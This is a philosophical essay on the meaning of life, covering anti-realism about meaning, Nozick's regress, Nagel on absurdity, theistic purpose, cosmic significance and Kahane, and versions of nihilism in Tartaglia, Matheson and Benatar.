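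Philosophers already accept this separation in ethics. J. J. C. Smart was a utilitarian about which acts are right and an expressivist about what moral judgements are. Hardly anyone thinks that people who reject objective moral facts must define a right act as one that satisfies the agent's desires. Evers thinks some writers on meaning have overlooked the distinction. Frankfurt defended his subjectivism partly by saying that attempts to make sense of objective value usually fail. Aaron Smuts rejected subjectivism, proposed that a life is meaningful if it leaves the world better off, and said that this committed him to realism. Neither inference works, because the question of what makes a life meaningful is separate from the question of what makes claims about value true. An anti-realist could adopt Metz's standard for a meaningful life without accepting his theory of value.

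One objection is that anti-realists would have to agree with Walter when he calls his own life meaningful. If "meaningful" means "ranks highly by the speaker's standards", what he says is true. Evers replies that when we say "no" to Walter, we may be disagreeing with his standards, not with his report of them. Similarly, if someone wonders aloud whether the keys are in the car, we can naturally answer "No, Beth has them" without denying that they were wondering. Evers's better reply is that anti-realists can reject this account of "meaningful". For an expressivist, Walter is expressing an attitude, and we express a conflicting one when we disagree. It is harder for a constructivist such as Street to criticise Walter, because she has to say that he has good reason to go on counting if his values are coherent.

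Wolf points out that people sometimes come to think their past pursuits were empty. Evers answers that they may be judging their old standards by their new ones. Someone who leaves a cult will probably make the stronger claim that serving the leader was always a waste of time. Expressivists can make this claim too, because the standards she now accepts can apply to her earlier life.

Evers admits that he has no decisive argument against the view that people who want a meaningful life want realist value, but he gives several reasons to doubt it. If meaning requires such value and there is none, the lives of Darwin and Einstein were meaningless, which few of us would conclude. An error theorist could answer that we are merely used to believing in objective value. Evers also imagines a world with only one inhabitant, who makes great discoveries that nobody else will ever learn about. He does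 not find it obvious that her life would be more meaningful if knowledge were objectively valuable. Her life might well be more meaningful if she could share her discoveries, but an anti-realist can agree with that.

His most interesting argument concerns beauty, since lives devoted to art are among the clearest examples of meaningful ones. If a painting doesn't move you, you cannot look at it and sincerely call it beautiful. This is hard to explain if beauty has nothing to do with our responses. But if beauty depends on our responses and can still make an artist's life meaningful, realists have to explain why other values that depend on our responses could not also make lives meaningful.

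Realists might say that beauty depends on us but that giving people experiences of beauty is objectively valuable. Evers objects that someone who promotes the easy-listening bandleader James Last might then lead a more meaningful life than someone who promotes Bach, because more people might enjoy the music. Realists can meet this objection by saying that some experiences of beauty are worth more than others, but they still have to explain why the value of those experiences must be independent of us when beauty itself is not.

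Anti-realists who call Walter's life trivial face the same difficulty they faced with Street's intelligent insects. People who admired grass counters could call our pursuits trivial, and nothing independent of both sets of standards would favour ours. This will disappoint anyone who hopes that her life is worthwhile by a standard that no valuer set. Evers has shown that examples like Walter's do not prove that a meaningful life requires such a standard, but has not shown that this hope is mistaken.

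## Does meaning need a source outside living agents?

People who want more than a human standard for their lives sometimes look for it in God or in a purpose of the universe itself. One argument for doing so is that nothing limited can supply its own meaning. But a god would also be a valuer, so a purpose from God would still come from a valuer, though not a human one.

### Nozick's regress

In the last chapter of *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick held that a life gets meaning by connecting with things beyond its limits. Suppose Rosa spends her life teaching. We can explain what her work means by pointing to her pupils, and what their lives mean by pointing to the town they sustain, then to the country and then to humanity. Each of these has limits, so we can ask what it means in relation to something beyond it. The questions seem to stop only at something with nothing outside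 it, which Nozick called the unlimited. According to *Transcending Limits*, an essay on this chapter, he thought that God's boundlessness explains how religions such as Christianity could give meaning to finite lives.

The regress does not prove that anything unlimited exists, because the regress might never end, or nothing might have meaning. If a thing gets meaning only from something beyond it, the unlimited has no meaning to give, because nothing is beyond it. Nozick suggested that the unlimited might be its own meaning, but then we need a reason why limited things cannot be their own meaning too. The idea of the unlimited is also puzzling, because something with no limits would apparently have to be both wholly kind and wholly cruel.

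Nozick also saw an easier way to end a chain of meaning. It can stop at something valuable for its own sake, which does not need a further meaning. When Rosa teaches a child to read, she connects with something outside herself, and the child's pleasure in reading may be good for its own sake. If so, the meaning of a person's life may require something beyond that person, but not something beyond all living beings.

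### Chains that end within a life

Thomas Nagel made a similar point about justification in "The Absurd" (1971). It is reasonable to take aspirin for a headache or to stop a child from touching a hot stove, even without a larger purpose. A justification that appealed to a larger purpose would also have to end somewhere, so nothing is gained by denying that justifications end within life, where they seem to. If every justification needed another one outside it, no series of justifications could be complete, even one that included God.

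Nagel also rejected the complaint that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He argued that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will not matter then.

He still thought that human life is absurd, but for another reason. A situation is ordinarily absurd when there is a conspicuous gap between what someone is seriously attempting and the facts, as when a man declares his love over the telephone to a recorded announcement. He can escape by hanging up. The absurdity that interested Nagel is harder to escape, because we cannot easily stop taking our lives seriously or lose the ability to step back from them. We devote years of effort to our work, health and reputations, yet when we step back we see that all this depends on habits and concerns that we could not defend without relying on them. We then go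 on as seriously as before. Nagel thought that a mouse's life is not absurd, because a mouse cannot step back from its life in this way.

On this account, a cosmic purpose would not solve the problem. Someone who can step back from her own career can also step back from the progress of history or the glory of God, and find her concern for it just as arbitrary.

Luper-Foy (1992), in *The absurdity of life*, argues that Nagel misdiagnosed the problem and exaggerated how hard it is to escape. People can remove some of the absurdity by changing their plans and how they justify them, although there are limits to how far they can or should go. Nagel's own aspirin example supports this. A woman who takes an aspirin because her head hurts does not claim that her headache matters to the universe, so stepping back does not contradict anything she thought. The clash seems to arise only when people think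 their concerns have a backing they lack. Nagel could reply that hardly anyone manages to be so modest about a whole life.

### Being made for something

Jean-Paul Sartre compared two ways of coming into existence. A craftsman who makes a paper knife knows what it is for before it exists. Sartre thought that nobody had made human beings in this way, and that we therefore have to choose our own purposes. Some theists accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion:

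1. Our lives have meaning only if human beings exist for a purpose.
2. Human beings exist for a purpose only if someone created them for one.
3. Only God could have done so.
4. So our lives have meaning only if God exists.

The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig writes that without God humanity is "a doomed race in a dying universe" (quoted in Kahane 2013, *Our Cosmic Insignificance*). Craig infers that it would then make no ultimate difference whether we had ever existed.

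Not everyone who believes in a cosmic purpose accepts the second step. Leslie, for instance, thought that the universe exists because it is good that it should exist, without a creator who intended it. The philosopher Philip Goff has also argued that the universe has a purpose and that such a purpose would make our lives more meaningful.

The first step is more doubtful. *Would Our Lives Be More Meaningful if the Universe Had a Purpose* (2024), a reply to Goff on the American Philosophical Association's blog, supposes that our cosmic purpose is to be food for a more rational species that will succeed us. We would then have a purpose, as a knife does, but this would hardly make our lives more meaningful. Schmidtz (2001), in *The Meanings of Life*, points out that a cow on a factory farm already has a purpose of this kind. He thinks people want a purpose they can embrace as their own, but also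 one that would be real even if they had not embraced it. Someone else's plan for them is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a purpose.

Kurt Baier, who introduced the distinction between the meaning of life and meaning in life, went further and thought it degrading for a person to have a purpose in the way a knife does. Asking a servant at a garden party "What are you for?" would insult him. A theist can fairly answer that God does not use people as a farmer uses cattle. Parents may hope that their child will be kind without treating the child as a tool, and God might hope for the same thing and leave us free to refuse. But this answer adds something to the original argument, since the purpose is now acceptable because it is good and not just because our creator had it in mind.

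### What makes God's purposes good?

Suppose God made us to help one another. Plato's question about what the gods love arises here too. If God wants this because helping is good, an atheist's lifetime of work in a hospital is just as worthwhile as a believer's. If helping is good only because God wants it, God could have made cruelty worthwhile by wanting it.

In *Neutral Nihilism*, Tartaglia (2025) gives an example that shows how unattractive the second answer is. A sadistic deity creates human beings because she enjoys watching them suffer. She is especially amused by a man who drags himself up 583 steps on bleeding knees to worship a good deity who does not exist. The man's suffering fulfils the purpose she created him for, but he would be better off with no cosmic purpose.

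Many theists reject both answers and say that God's own nature is the standard of goodness. On this view, kindness is good because it resembles God, who could not have been cruel. This avoids the problem of the sadist, but one can still ask why a kind god would be a fit standard and a cruel one would not. If the reason is that kindness is good, we are judging God by a standard we could also apply to human beings. The theist may reply that explanations have to stop somewhere and that this one stops at God's nature. That is reasonable, but someone whose explanation stops at the kindness of a nurse or a friend can give the same reply.

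God might still make our lives more meaningful in other ways. He could reunite people with those they have lost, ensure that no good work is wasted, or give people an eternity to finish what they started. These benefits would come from what God does for people, not from his assigning them a role.

### Does it have to last?

Tolstoy asked whether his life had any meaning that death would not destroy. Frugé, in *Permanent Value*, sets out the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's version of this worry: an activity has meaning only if it makes a permanent difference to the world; nothing we do will make a permanent difference; so nothing we do has meaning now. The second premise is fairly safe, since the universe will probably end up cold and empty.

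Most philosophers who discuss the argument reject the first premise. Nozick doubted that permanence alone could make anything valuable. Sisyphus's labour, for example, lasts forever and is still pointless. Schmidtz quotes Baier's remark that the world is "no less beautiful for coming to an end". He also thinks pessimists go wrong by finding somewhere our lives have no effect, such as a distant galaxy or the far future, and concluding that our lives have no effect anywhere. Someone who wants to know whether her life has made a difference would do better to look at its effect on her family.

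Frugé thinks these replies leave a different worry unanswered. Later events in a person's life can change how valuable the earlier parts are for that person. If a poor student toils for years and becomes a successful surgeon, the success redeems the toil, but if the student has a breakdown and fails, the toil was for nothing. People can therefore keep, add to or lose the value they have built up. If things can be valuable for you only while you are alive, you lose all of that value when you die, and from then on, as far as you are concerned, it is as if you had never lived.

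Frugé answers that people continue to exist after death as abstract objects, and so can keep the value of their lives. That is a large metaphysical commitment, and it may not be necessary. Value for a person can depend on that person being alive and still be fully real at the time. Even if nothing is good for Tolstoy today, many things were good for him when he was alive. He might say that this is not enough, because he wanted his life to go on being good for him. But there is no time at which lacking this makes him worse off, since he had the value while he was alive and no longer exists to miss it.

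### Small, but perhaps important

The observable universe is at least 93 billion light years across, and many people feel insignificant when they think about its size. Even Wolf, who thinks that lives can be meaningful, accepts that they have no cosmic significance. Bernard Williams thought the worry was confused, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could have or lack significance.

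Kahane replies that Williams confuses where value comes from with how much we take into account. Taking the cosmic standpoint just means considering everything there is. A constructivist or an expressivist can do this as well as a realist, just as someone who thinks numbers are a human invention can still calculate the age of the universe.

The size of the universe does not affect how valuable we are. A toothache would hurt just as much in a universe the size of a matchbox. But Kahane distinguishes value from significance, which depends on what else of value there is. A stain on your suit is just as bad at the scene of a terrible accident as on an ordinary day, but at the accident it deserves no attention. Our cosmic significance therefore depends on whether there is valuable life elsewhere.

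| What has value elsewhere | Value on Earth | Value elsewhere | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| one planet like ours | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 999 planets like ours | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |

Nobody knows whether the first row is correct. If it is, life on Earth is as important as anything could be, however small the planet is. That would not make each of us important, since every individual shares the planet with billions of other people. It would also not show that life is good. If suffering outweighs happiness here and nothing elsewhere has value, then life on Earth makes the universe as a whole bad.

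Benatar objects that we cannot be important to the universe when nothing we do has any real effect beyond the Earth. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, answers with an imaginary device that changes the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Using it would give us enormous influence on the universe, but we would be no more important than before, because it doesn't matter where those planets go. Importance also doesn't depend on how far an effect reaches. The mayor of New York City is more important than the governor of Alaska, who is responsible for far more land. Benatar could accept both examples and still insist that importance requires an effect that is far-reaching as well as valuable, but it is hard to see why the reach should matter once we have counted the value.

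A more serious difficulty is that Kahane measures importance by the difference something makes to the overall balance of good and bad. If the joys and sufferings on Earth cancelled out exactly, we would have no importance at all by this measure. This seems wrong, because a universe with billions of joys and agonies is very different from an empty one. Elsewhere, Kahane says that whether a universe contains anything of value is one of its most important properties, and that standard fits this case better.

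Kahane's argument also depends on how much value lifeless worlds have. If Moore was right in 1903 that unseen beauty has a little value, there may be trillions of magnificent canyons on dead planets, and together they might be worth more than we are. Kahane finds it absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because it contains so many canyons. He concludes that such things either have no value unless somebody contemplates them, or have a kind of value that could never add up to ours, no matter how many of them there were.

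Kahane turns Craig's argument around. If a perfect being of infinite value exists, we cannot be the most important thing in the universe, and our value is negligible beside that being's. We could be central only if God did not exist. Craig might reply that believers do not want to be the most important beings, just as a child who wants to matter to her parents does not hope to be more important than they are.

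This reply points to a limit on what cosmic significance can do for anyone. The discovery of a thousand planets full of happy people would be wonderful news. It would make us much less important by Kahane's reckoning, but it would not make a good friendship or a life spent teaching any less meaningful. Kahane agrees that many meaningful lives are not important in any interesting sense.

### Living without a cosmic purpose

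Tartaglia is an existential nihilist, but he thinks the absence of a cosmic purpose is neither good nor bad. Unlike an error theorist, he accepts that some things have value. He argues that saving a drowning child is valuable to human beings whether or not it serves a cosmic goal, and that a strong swimmer who would not save the child without such a goal would be a monster. He also thinks that wanting a beer is a good enough reason to go to the pub.

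Tartaglia thinks most people assume that nihilism of this kind would be terrible news because of how we use the word "pointless". We usually call an activity pointless when it fails to serve some goal. Striking wet matches is pointless for someone who wants a fire, though it may have a point for a comedian who wants a laugh. But a nihilist who calls human life pointless means that there is no cosmic goal for it to serve, so life cannot be failing to serve one. Tartaglia also rejects the "sunny" nihilism of the journalist Wendy Syfret, who felt immediate relief when it struck her, as she walked home from a stressful job, that she was just a piece of meat on a rock in space. He thinks she was happy to lose an oppressive belief, and had not discovered anything good about life.

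To test his view, Tartaglia imagines two artists who live identical lives in different worlds. In one world, the purpose of human life is to create beauty, and in the other, human life has no purpose. Both artists believe they are serving a cosmic purpose, and only one of them is right, but Tartaglia sees no reason for the other to mind, because creating beauty was a good thing to do anyway. He would say something different about people who give up a great deal for a reward after death, because they do lose something if the reward never comes. He suspects this is why nihilism has such a bad name, since the purposes people have most often believed in came with a promise of eternal life.

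The example is persuasive about how well the artists' lives go from day to day, but less so about an artist who wanted above all to contribute to the universe's purpose. She does not get what she wanted, even if she never finds out, and people who think it is bad for us when our deepest wishes fail will say her life went worse. Tartaglia compares this kind of loss to not belonging to a species that lives for 150 years, and calls it trivial. But people can reasonably regret that life is so short, even though nobody promised them a longer one.

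Tartaglia also holds that without a cosmic purpose there is no authoritative way to evaluate human life as a whole. We could compare its pleasure with its pain, but he thinks we might just as well judge it by its sporting achievements. This does not fit well with the rest of his view. If saving a child is valuable without a cosmic purpose, suffering can be bad without one too, and then a world in which nearly everyone was in agony would be bad. Suffering is a less arbitrary measure of such a world than sporting achievement. Tartaglia does show, however, that the absence of a purpose is not by itself a reason to condemn life.

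*The Poetics of Nothingness*, published in the journal *Philosophy & Social Criticism* in January 2026, presents a more political version of this outlook. It connects nihilism with the absence of transcendent foundations for ethical and political values and with the question of whether life has a meaning, and it calls its position "life-valuable nihilism". The label need not be a contradiction, since constructivists and expressivists value many things without thinking that anything beyond human life supports them. Even Parfit, a realist, did not think that the badness of agony depended on a god. But "nihilism" may not be the right name for such a position, since most people who hold something like it do not call themselves nihilists.

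### The claim that no life is worth living

In *The Incoherence of Soft Nihilism*, Matheson (2017) uses "nihilism" for the much gloomier view that no life is worth living, all things considered. He attributes this view to Schopenhauer, Nagel and Benatar. As he reconstructs Schopenhauer's argument, nothing beyond the natural world makes life worthwhile, so only a surplus of happiness over suffering could, and the nature of life makes that surplus impossible.

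Tartaglia could accept the first of these claims and reject the conclusion, which also depends on the other two. Both are open to doubt. Friendship or understanding might make a life worthwhile even if it contained more suffering than happiness. Schopenhauer thought a surplus of happiness was impossible because he believed that pleasure is only relief, which is doubtful.

Nagel's view is closer to Tartaglia's than to Schopenhauer's. Matheson reads him as holding that a life is worthwhile only if it keeps its value when viewed from a detached point of view, and that no life does. But Nagel argued that we can take an aspirin or save a child from a burn without any outside justification, and he did not think that absurdity was a reason for distress. He also thought that life has some value of its own.

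All three philosophers thought that it can be better to go on living than to stop. Matheson argues that this is inconsistent with the gloomy view. He says that calling something worthwhile means that doing it is better than not doing it. So if going on living in a certain way is better than not living at all, living that way is worthwhile, and at least one life is worth living.

The argument depends on what counts as a life. Suppose Otto's first forty years were worth −10 and the rest will be worth +3. His whole life comes to −7, and a pessimist may say it would have been better if it had never begun. But going on is better for Otto than stopping, because the bad years are over whatever he does. Matheson treats a new career or a new family as the start of a new life, so for him Otto's later years are a life worth living. A pessimist who was talking about whole lives, from birth to death,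 can agree that Otto is better off going on and not contradict himself.

Benatar also thinks that death is itself a great harm, so he can reply that even if Otto's remaining years were slightly bad, dying might be worse for him. By Matheson's definition, those years would then be worth living, and Benatar would have to stop saying that no life is worth living. But the argument gives him no reason to withdraw the claim that every life is regrettable overall, which is how Matheson reports his view.
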